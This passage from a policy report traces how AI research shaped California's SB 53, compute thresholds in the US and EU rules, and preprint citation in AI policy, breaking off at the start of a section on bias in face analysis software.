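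Hemmerich and colleagues found that in an earlier fight over federal tobacco rules, opponents relied more than supporters on sources without peer review. In AI, all sides cite preprints, probably because most new research first appears there and anyone can read it for free. Of the 921 different preprints in the comments, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. Others are probably still under review, so the final proportion will be higher.

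Tran and colleagues compare their 41.9% with a 2025 study by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne, which they say found that the citation of preprints in "AI policy documents" rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. Those documents are almost certainly academic papers rather than government documents. Suh and Byrne's study replaced an earlier one by Suh, Bang and Han (2025), *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, which searched the Web of Science for publications with the keywords "AI" and "policy". Suh, Bang and Han state that they did not focus on government publications. Pooling their figures for the United States, Europe and South Korea gives 3.7% for 2015 and 38.5% for 2024, close to the numbers Tran and colleagues quote.

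The two percentages also measure different things, so the similarity between 40% and 41.9% is a coincidence. Suh and colleagues counted the share of papers that cited at least one arXiv preprint, while Tran and colleagues counted the share of research citations that were to preprints. If ten papers had 50 references each and four of the papers cited one preprint each, the rate would be 40% by the first measure and 0.8% by the second.

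The keyword search probably inflated the result as well. In machine learning, a "policy" is the rule a program uses to choose its actions, so a search for "AI" and "policy" will return technical papers that have nothing to do with government and cite arXiv heavily. The study is decent evidence that academics who write about AI cite preprints much more than they used to, but it provides no evidence about what officials cite.

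Academics in other fields have also turned to preprints. Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, found that nearly one in five articles in long-established journals cited at least one preprint at the peak in 2021. A growing share of those citations went to preprints that had not been formally published. Miura and Sakata concluded that neither the growing supply of preprints nor a few famous ones could explain the shift.

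Officials may be slower to accept preprints. *Quantifying Policy Responses to a Global Emergency* (2020) examined policy documents from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when preprint servers were publishing about ten times as many papers on the disease as peer-reviewed journals. Governments needed new findings, but their documents still drew mainly on the journals. The comparison with AI is inexact because officials and international bodies wrote the COVID-19 documents, whereas outsiders wrote Tran and colleagues' comments. Medicine also has journals that could review urgent papers in weeks. AI policy has fewer places to publish quickly, so an official who insisted on peer review would have to ignore much of the recent work.

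In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which tells agencies to base decisions on science that is reproducible, transparent and subject to unbiased peer review. The order gives agencies a formal reason to be cautious about preprints. An agency could use a comment's reliance on preprints as a reason to discount conclusions it disliked, and might hesitate to cite those preprints in defence of a rule even if it liked the conclusions. Either response would disadvantage groups that cite the newest AI research, though nobody has yet tested whether agencies apply the order this way.

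According to *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers in October 2025 unless they had passed peer review, after a surge of AI-generated submissions. The article argues that a rule like this brings the weaknesses of peer review into a channel that was useful because it avoided them.

The rule is likely to affect policy research more than most technical work. Arguments about AI governance are often published as position papers, and policy documents cite review articles more than any other kind of paper. *Sci2Pol* (2025) summarises figures from Fang and colleagues showing that policy documents had cited 8.2% of reviews across all fields, nearly twice the share for ordinary articles. Authors can still post such papers on their institute's website the day they finish them, but Overton's software is less likely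 to find them there, and Tran and colleagues' method might count them as websites. The measured use of AI research could therefore fall even if officials read as much of it as before.

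## How did an expert report become California's frontier AI law?

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and asked three experts what the state should do instead. Their report came out in June 2025, and that September he signed SB 53, the first American law on the safety of such models. The report and the drafts of the bill are public, and legislative staff wrote down which parts of the report they were using. Few AI laws have such good evidence of how research reached lawmakers, but it is still hard to say what SB 53 would have contained without the report.

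### From a veto to a signature

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the vetoed bill, SB 1047. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations in training. Biden's 2023 executive order used the same FLOP threshold. Developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an independent auditor and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen the rules. If a model killed people, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it.

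In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill regulated models by size, regardless of their use. He said that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He asked for a report from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had argued against SB 1047 in *Fortune* that August. The draft report's outside reviewers included supporters of the bill, such as Yoshua Bengio.

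Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). When the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) heard it on 8 April, the bill only protected whistleblowers at AI companies and set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes some disappointment among safety advocates that the reporting and auditing rules had been dropped, and says many people were watching the governor's working group.

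The group published a draft on 18 March, received more than 60 sets of comments and released the final version on 17 June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill. They argued that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and that tobacco and oil companies had used the same advantage to keep damaging research from the public. They concluded that governments should make AI companies disclose what they know and let outsiders check it, an approach they called "trust but verify". As evidence that companies disclose little, they cited an index scoring 14 major developers on openness. The average score was 31% for openness about steps taken to reduce risk and 15% for openness about what happens once people are using the models.

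On 8 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener expanded SB 53 to require developers to publish their safety protocols and a report with each new model, and to tell the Attorney General about serious incidents. A committee of the Assembly, the legislature's lower house, added independent audits and other requirements on 16 July. In early September, after negotiations with companies and the governor's staff, Wiener removed or weakened many of these provisions. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

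### Recommendations and provisions

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | The report's advice | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | A safety protocol, public in redacted form | Companies should publish how they test for risks, reduce them and secure their models | Large developers publish a framework, and a risk summary with each new model, with secrets redacted |
| Incident reporting | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users, with a narrow definition at first | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report |
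| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Consider covering risks that break no law; weigh the benefits of covering contractors against the cost | Covers grave dangers that break no law, but only for employees who work on safety risks |
| Third-party assessment | Independent audits | Independent checks, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models | Companies disclose how far outsiders took part; no audits and no protection for researchers |
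| Scope | 10^26 FLOP and a $100 million training cost | Do not rely on computation alone; avoid generic measures of company size; make updating easy | 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue; a state department suggests updates each year |

The law follows the report most closely on publication and incident reporting, and least closely on third-party assessment, where the report was less specific than people on both sides later implied. Bommasani and colleagues praised independent auditing in general terms, but the protection they proposed in detail was a "safe harbor" for outside researchers. Companies' terms of service often forbid safety research on their models, and researchers who do it anyway risk a ban or a lawsuit. SB 53 never included such a protection. Bommasani and colleagues also classed a contractor that a developer pays to assess its model as a second party,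 and valued third parties because they have no contract with the company. By that definition, an auditor hired by the developer might not count as a third party.

Wiener had already proposed CalCompute, the law's other main component, in SB 1047. It did not come from the report, and the working group treated public funding for computing as outside its remit.

Wiener's staff clearly had the report when they revised the bill. The July version opened with findings, which are declarations that impose no duties, and six of them repeated sentences from the report almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues had listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". The bill copied that sentence but left out third-party evaluations, and at that point it did not require audits either.

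### What the September amendments removed

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its analysis for the 11 September hearing that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", and listed what Wiener had removed from the bill since July.

| Provision | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
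| Revenue that triggers the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Summarised in confidence for the state's Office of Emergency Services |
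| Changes to the law's scope | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |

Staff seem to have noticed how much the bill had changed. In July they wrote that it incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" of the working group, and in September they wrote that it incorporated "some" of them.

The higher revenue threshold means that smaller companies must publish much less. Under the July version, a company with $300 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have had to publish its safety protocol and the results of its risk assessments. Under the final law, its public report need only cover basic facts about the model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. The company must still report serious incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

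Some of the changes fit the report's advice. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow definition of incidents so that regulators were not overwhelmed with reports, and had said that companies could safely give sensitive information to a government with good security. But they had also valued reports of near misses, and the theft of a model that has not yet hurt anyone is a clear example. In July, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) gave the theft of technical details as an example of what companies would have to report, but two months later the bill no longer covered most such thefts.

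Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said at the September hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He also said that they brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. The new, lighter duties for smaller developers did so, but dropping audits hardly did.

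It is harder to find out who asked for each cut. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Wiener said he could not recall the details, and that his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate released letters to its committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. His staff confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, an industry group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Another Encode official, Sunny Gandhi, said companies had pressed Wiener's team about whistleblowers who might reveal trade secrets.

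The report said that protecting contractors and third parties might improve accountability but would also cost more, and it left the choice to legislators. The Public Press also writes that the expert panel recommended these protections, which goes further than the report did. The cut went against what many of the bill's supporters wanted, but it did not contradict the report.

### Forty-three footnotes

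The committee's September analysis is a good place to see how officials cite research. It has 43 footnotes.

| Type of source | Footnotes |
|---|---|
| The California report | 9 |
| *International AI Safety Report* | 9 |
| News articles | 7 |
| Technology companies and their executives | 5 |
| Preprints | 4 |
| Books | 3 |
| Other web pages | 3 |
| Journal articles | 1 |
| Bills | 1 |
| No source (the meaning of "CAPTCHA") | 1 |

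(One footnote that literally refers to a one-sentence public statement gives page numbers that fit only the *International AI Safety Report*, so it is included there.)

Eighteen of the 42 footnotes that have a source cite one of two expert reports, and only five cite a research paper directly. Staff got most of their research second-hand, much as Cao and colleagues found for AI policy documents in general. The expert reports had already selected and summarised the research, so a paper that neither report used had little chance of reaching the committee.

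Where the footnotes appear matters more than how many there are. All five research papers are cited in the background section on the dangers of AI, where one supports a story about a drug-design program that generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Six of the nine citations of the California report accompany staff's explanations of provisions such as incident reporting. Despite this difference, Overton would record one link to the report and one to the paper on toxic molecules.

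Two of the nine citations come from opponents. Both appear in a letter, reprinted in the analysis, from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. The groups fairly quoted the report's warning that small companies can build dangerous models and that generic measures of company size are a poor way to decide who is covered. Their other citation was weaker. They objected to giving the state confidential summaries of internal risk assessments and said the working group had warned against such disclosure. But the passage they quoted is about making the details of vulnerabilities public, and the report says elsewhere that companies can give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk.

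Staff wrote the September analysis after Wiener had amended the bill, so its citations mostly explain decisions he had already made. The July analysis is better evidence of influence, because in it the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed changes and gave its reasons. It put forward six main amendments, apart from the penalties, and cited the report in support of four:

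- Developers should publish the capability levels at which they consider a model dangerous.
- A revenue threshold should supplement the computation threshold.
- The state should publish yearly summaries of incidents.
- Independent auditors should check whether developers follow their own protocols.

The first three survived in some form, and the audits did not. (Staff also used the report to justify delaying audits until 2030, because its summary of public comments described an immature auditing industry.)

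Even in July, a citation could mislead readers about where a provision came from. Staff introduced the revenue threshold as a response to the report's doubts about relying on computation alone, but the report advised against generic thresholds of that kind. The $100 million figure came from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing, so someone counting citations would wrongly credit the working group with it.

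### Would the law have been different?

Most of the ideas in SB 53 are older than the report. SB 1047 already included published protocols, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, audits and the 10^26 compute threshold. The whistleblower provisions were in SB 53 before the working group released its draft. At the September hearing the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said they had been in the bill from the beginning and the report had supported them, a clear example of symbolic use of research.

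New York is a rough comparison, because its legislature had no commissioned report. It passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, five days before the final Californian report came out. The bill also required developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York's legislators could have read the March draft of the Californian report, but the similarity suggests that these ideas were already common among people who wrote AI bills.

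The groups behind the bill would have pushed for something like it even without the report. In California, advocacy groups often "sponsor" a bill, meaning they propose it or organise support for it. SB 53's sponsors were the Secure AI Project, Encode and Economic Security California Action, and the last two had also sponsored SB 1047. The report by the governor's own experts gave them a better argument. The day after the July amendments, Encode AI (2025) announced that the new provisions drew on the working group's recommendations.

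The law also required little that the leading companies were not already doing. Anthropic wrote to the committee that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. The company contrasted the disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and said that without a law companies might cut back their safety work to compete. A developer that already publishes its framework has an interest in making its rivals do the same. Anthropic's support suggests that a disclosure law could have won some industry backing without the report, though one major company's support doesn't show that the report was unimportant.

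Wiener may also have expanded the bill when he did because the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 a week earlier, on 1 July, to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. The vote made it less likely that federal law would block the bill.

Finally, Newsom was always likely to sign. He had asked for the report, so vetoing a bill based on it would have been awkward, and his staff had helped to negotiate the final text. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), says that the law builds on the report's recommendations. In it, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said more cautiously that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

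Even so, the report probably made some difference. In the spring, Wiener's bill kept only the whistleblower rules from among the duties that companies had fought in SB 1047. Within three weeks of the final report, he brought back several of the others as disclosure requirements and credited the working group. He could have included them in February if he had thought he could get them past the governor without the report. The copied findings are near-conclusive evidence, in process-tracing terms, that the drafters used the report, and the committee's July analysis shows that staff turned particular passages into clauses.

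On this reading, the report mainly made a second attempt politically possible and, to a lesser extent, shaped some of the provisions. The first effect depended heavily on who had requested the report. If the same researchers had published the same text on their own initiative, Newsom could have ignored it much more easily, and Wiener could not have presented his bill as the advice of the governor's experts. However, Newsom had already promised some form of regulation in his veto message, so he might have accepted a narrower bill in 2025 without any report. The correspondence that could settle this, between Wiener's office and the governor's staff, is not public.

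### Copies in New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, did not sign the RAISE Act until December 2025. According to the Public Press, citing the news outlet City & State New York, she first sent legislators a draft that replaced their whole bill with text almost identical to SB 53. Industry groups had lobbied her to match California. The bill's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, kept some of their stricter provisions in the final negotiations.

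The resulting law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, the same figures as in SB 53. The law keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents from New York's own bill.

The working group's ideas may therefore have reached New York through SB 53, but only as they stood after the September negotiations. Neither of the two matching figures was in the report. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against generic revenue thresholds and proposed no penalties. If other states copy a law based on a think tank's work, they will probably copy the law's compromises too.

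Illinois went further than California on audits. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The Californian provision that Wiener dropped would have started audits two years later.

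The Californian report may have made third-party audits more respectable in Illinois, but it can't have introduced legislators there to the idea. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills with annual third-party audits, and SB 1047 had included audits the year before.

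## How did compute thresholds get into AI rules?

SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same number Biden's executive order used two years earlier. This is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Biden's order contained the first one in any government's rules, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025). The EU, the US Treasury, California and New York have since adopted their own, although many researchers think computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

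### What the number counts

To train a model, computers carry out an enormous number of additions and multiplications. A compute threshold counts the total, however long the work takes, so it resembles the distance a car has travelled and not its speed. (News reports sometimes confuse the two. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024) described 10^26 as a rate per second, which no computer comes near.)

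*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, estimates the cost of reaching 10^26 operations. Clark assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip does about 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Reaching 10^26 would then take 34.7 million chip-hours, or nearly five months on 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $69 million, or about $104 million with 50% added for bugs and failed runs. Reaching 10^25 would cost about $10 million.

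Regulators also have to decide which computation counts toward a threshold. Pistillo and colleagues note that most estimates include only the final run of a model's main training. The EU counts all computation used to improve a model before release, including later training on narrower data and the production of synthetic data. A model could therefore be under 10^25 operations by the usual estimate and over it by the EU's method.

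Some of the duties regulators had in mind, such as protecting a model from theft, apply during training, so a company has to know whether the rules cover a model before anyone can test it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* that no rigorous method could predict which planned models would have dangerous abilities. But developers budget for computation in advance, and models trained with more of it generally make fewer errors and can do more.

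Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, listed other advantages of compute thresholds in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024). A cloud provider can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design. Only rich developers can reach a high threshold, so the rules spare universities and small firms. A company could also escape regulation by deliberately doing badly on a test, without making its model much weaker, whereas using less computation to stay under a threshold usually does weaken the model.

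### Who chose 10^26?

Anderljung and 23 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023. They proposed safety standards, reports to regulators and possibly licences for frontier models. In an appendix on legal definitions, they listed some options for deciding which models to cover but made no definite recommendation. One option was to cover any broadly capable model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, which they estimated would cost nearly $100 million or more. They noted that as algorithms improve, more and more capable models would fall below a fixed threshold. They suggested that a formula could lower the threshold over time, much as American laws adjust sums of money for inflation.

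Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Both thresholds were provisional. Chilson (2024), a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, complained to a House committee that the order imposed new regulation without authorisation from Congress. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which, like adopting it, did not require a vote in Congress.

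The case that the White House took the number from the paper rests on the dates and the matching figure. The dates leave some doubt because the current version of the paper is a revision from November 2023, after the order. But Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, quotes the figure as part of the July paper, so it was probably in the original version.

The match would be weak evidence anyway. In 2023 the most advanced models had passed 10^25, but none was known to have reached 10^26. According to KSL, the people who wrote these rules wanted to separate the best existing models from the next generation. Anyone looking for a round number between the two would have chosen 10^26, even without the paper.

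The biological threshold is more distinctive and probably came from another source, since Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models, such as those that design toxic molecules, to other rules. One possible source is RAND, whose staff gave the White House technical help with the order.

The paper and the order may both have drawn on AI companies. Three of the paper's six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, other authors worked at Microsoft and Cohere, and the acknowledgements thank Clark. The White House was negotiating voluntary safety commitments with several of the same companies that summer. By then, as Heim notes, developers had become less willing to publish how much computation they used, so they knew best which number would separate current models from future ones.

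If the companies did suggest the threshold, they suggested one that none of their released models was known to have crossed. That would have suited them, but someone who honestly thought the next generation of models was the one to worry about would have proposed the same thing. The companies' role, like the paper's influence on the order, is inferred from who was in contact with whom. Heim wrote in April 2024 that his views drew on a year of discussions with governments, think tanks and others. This is direct evidence that researchers and officials were talking while officials were writing the rules, though it doesn't show who persuaded whom.

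### General-purpose AI enters the European Act

The EU's threshold has a longer history, because the EU first had to decide whether to regulate models at all. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use. Software that screens job applicants would face strict duties, and a spam filter would not. A model with thousands of uses fitted none of the categories, and its developer was expected only to cooperate with the firms that built products on it.

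The dates don't support the simplest form of the common account, given for example in the Berkman Klein Center's *EU AI Act* (2023), that ChatGPT exposed this gap.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its first paper on the draft |
| November 2021 | A draft by Slovenia, then chairing the talks between member states, exempts general-purpose AI |
| Mid-2022 | A French draft gives its developers some duties |
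| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | Member states adopt a common position that includes duties |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament votes for duties on models whatever their use |
| 28 November 2023 | A Spanish draft sets a threshold of 10^26 |
| 7 December 2023 | The compromise text says 10^25 |

The Future of Life Institute released its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) more than a year before ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* (2026), Risto Uuk, who runs the institute's European policy work, writes that the institute and others warned in that summer's public consultation that the draft did not deal with general-purpose AI. He is an interested party, but the date of the position paper supports his account. Belgium made a similar point in comments to the Council of the EU (2021), which represents member states, observing that companies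 can repurpose AI systems for various uses.

General-purpose AI first entered the text as an exemption. Under Slovenia's Article 52a, selling such a system would not by itself bring it under the Act, and the duties would fall on whoever put it to a regulated use. Uuk calls this the earliest hint that these systems might need their own treatment, which is generous, since the clause exempted their developers. Still, a separate article gave later drafters a place to add duties, as one contributor pointed out at the time in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on a forum for people worried about long-term risks.

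France used the opening, and the common position of December 2022 kept duties for developers. Negotiators had prepared that text in November, before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have prompted it. But the duties were weak, because member states left the details for later and a developer could avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

ChatGPT had more effect on the Parliament, which had not yet settled its position. By January 2023 more than 100 million people had used it. In June the Parliament voted to make developers identify and reduce risks in their models regardless of how customers used them. ChatGPT helps to explain why the duties became stricter, but not why the Act included duties in the first place. This is close to what Kingdon would predict, since the proposal already existed when the public began paying attention.

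### What did the Future of Life Institute contribute?

The Future of Life Institute kept publishing while the governments negotiated. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cited a warning from ALLAI, a Dutch group, that leaving general-purpose AI systems out could stifle innovation. According to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022), the institute wanted the systems' creators to share responsibility for safety with European companies. Most of the creators were American, so this gave governments an economic reason to agree.

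Its *Future Proofing The AI Act* (2022) argued that a single flaw in a general-purpose model spreads to everything built on it, and gave the example of a model with an anti-Muslim bias. An organisation founded to prevent catastrophes was therefore using the example of discrimination, which EU lawmakers already wanted to prevent. Researchers who mainly study present harms also opposed exempting general-purpose models. In spring 2023 the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* made that argument, with more than 50 signatories.

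The final Act gives every developer of a general-purpose model some duties, much as the Future of Life Institute had asked. The institute took a public position early and runs a widely used website about the Act, so officials had many chances to see its arguments. It is harder to say that the Act would have been different without the institute. Belgium, ALLAI and AI Now had similar concerns, and European firms had their own reasons to want American developers to share the burden. The institute probably got the subject discussed sooner, but the political pressure after ChatGPT's release might well have led to the same duties.

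### From 10^26 to 10^25 in nine days

These early papers contain little about where the EU's number came from, because the threshold entered the talks late. Parliament's text required developers to document the computing power they used, and RCG, a campaign group, pointed out that this could be the basis for a threshold. Kutterer credits GovAI with the idea of regulating by computation, and says the final negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26.

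On 28 November 2023 Spain, then chairing the member states, circulated the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The draft presumed that a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP had "high impact capabilities". A second threshold, 10,000 registered business users, measured a model's reach. The draft came four weeks after Biden's order and used the same compute number, which suggests copying, but it did not explain the choice.

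France, Germany and Italy did not support the Spanish presidency's approach, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*, and France and Germany wanted lighter rules than Parliament did. Meanwhile, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that, for models between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, Parliament's duties would cost developers 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The think tank recommended stricter duties from 10^24 FLOP.

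By 7 December the text said 10^25, as Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported. The public documents do not show who asked for the change. The most likely explanation is that Parliament wanted strict duties for models that people were already using. The strict category included GPT-4 at 10^25 but would have been empty at 10^26, since Heim knew of no public model that large even the following April. The new figure was halfway, in powers of ten, between Spain's and The Future Society's. That looks like a bargain, but it is an inference from the figures and the dates. Kutterer says an unpublished Commission proposal guided the deal.

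Two days after the agreement, Hacker (2023) cited The Future Society's study in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* and complained that the 10^25 threshold was too high, because only GPT-4 and a few other models exceeded it. The citation shows that an academic critic knew of the study by then, but not that the negotiators did. France accepted the deal after securing regular updates of the threshold, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*.

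The EU's Digital Services Act already put basic duties on all online platforms and heavier ones on the very large, and Kutterer shows that the AI Act copies this structure. The EU therefore did not need AI researchers to suggest stricter rules for bigger companies. The research most plausibly supplied the idea of measuring size by compute, and negotiators then bargained over how high to set the threshold.

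### Poor proxy or useful filter?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led Cohere's research division, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds in July 2024. She found no clear scientific support for using computation as a proxy for risk and called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, but that paper had admitted the measure's main weakness and stated that its authors did not all endorse every claim, so her criticism was less of a reversal than it seems.

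Compute thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, which amounts to a tenfold increase in about two and a half years. At that pace, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in April 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order, but it would still fall below the American threshold.

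Developers can also make a model more capable without much more training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. Companies can let a finished model use more computation on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make models below the threshold as capable as those above it, though the gains level off without substantial further work by researchers.

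The same threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26. Many of them will be ordinary by then. Raising the threshold would exempt those models, but also more of the small, efficient ones that worry Hooker, and lowering it would do the reverse.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that computation is an imperfect proxy for risk. They argue that it should serve only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations would then be used to determine what safeguards those models need. Biden's order fits this approach well, since it required little more than reporting. The EU's Act goes further by requiring developers of models above the threshold to assess and reduce risks, though a developer can argue that its model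 is not dangerous.

This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since a closer look costs little compared with training. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that they miss dangerous models, because the filter never picks out anything below the threshold. To address this, the EU lets the Commission designate smaller models itself, but that depends on officials noticing them.

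### Why the idea spread anyway

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act, agreed in 2023 | 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk: testing, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| US Treasury rule on investment in China, from January 2025 | 10^25, or 10^24 for biological models | A ban on certain deals, with notification from 10^23 |
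| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | 10^26 | Disclosure, with heavier duties for large companies |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Safety frameworks and incident reports |

The lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn write in *Beyond FLOPs* that neither the EU nor American regulators explained why they chose different compute thresholds. Lawmakers adopted the thresholds without a settled scientific case for any particular number, so something else must have made them attractive.

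Compute thresholds got into AI rules partly because critics had no other number that a developer could calculate before training, though they could show that a threshold would miss dangerous models. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told KSL that the threshold was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have". The Centre for Future Generations' *EU AI Act* likewise calls the EU's mechanism imperfect but the best available.

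A high threshold also had almost no effect at first, so companies could accept it. Scott Wiener defended SB 1047 by pointing out that its 10^26 threshold excluded existing models, which developers had already tested. Anthropic called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed SB 53. By contrast, Clark had expected the EU's lower threshold to cover far more companies than the people who drafted it realised.

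Negotiators who disagreed about how much to regulate could also agree on the measure and bargain over the figure, as they did in Brussels, and officials could change the figure later. In 2025 the Commission set a separate threshold of 10^23 to help define a general-purpose model, up from 10^22 in its draft guidelines (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). That year its research centre published advice on the thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote. Researchers' influence on the rules is better documented at this stage than when negotiators first chose the numbers.

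A number is also easy to copy, because a legislature can take 10^26 from another law without creating an agency or understanding how it was chosen. California kept the figure after Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, partly because it regulated models by size, and after the state's experts had advised against relying on computation alone.

Compute thresholds have not spread to every kind of AI law. Colorado's law covers systems that help make important decisions about people, in areas such as housing and employment, and Utah and Texas also regulate uses of AI. The size of a model hardly matters for those purposes. Thresholds may also become harder to agree on for frontier models. If the forecast of 81 models above 10^26 is right, legislators who accepted a threshold when it applied to almost nobody will have to decide whether they still want it when it applies to dozens of models.

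## How far did three other AI proposals get?

The Californian report and the compute threshold both ended up in law, which is partly why people have written so much about them. Most proposals stop earlier, including a test of bias in face analysis software, a plan to give academics public computing power, and a ban on state AI laws.

### Measuring bias in face analysis

Several companies sell software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested such products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two photograph collections that researchers used to score face analysis software, so a product could do badly on darker faces and still score well. They therefore tested the products on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African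 and three Nordic countries, sorted by sex and by a six-point scale of skin type that dermatologists use.

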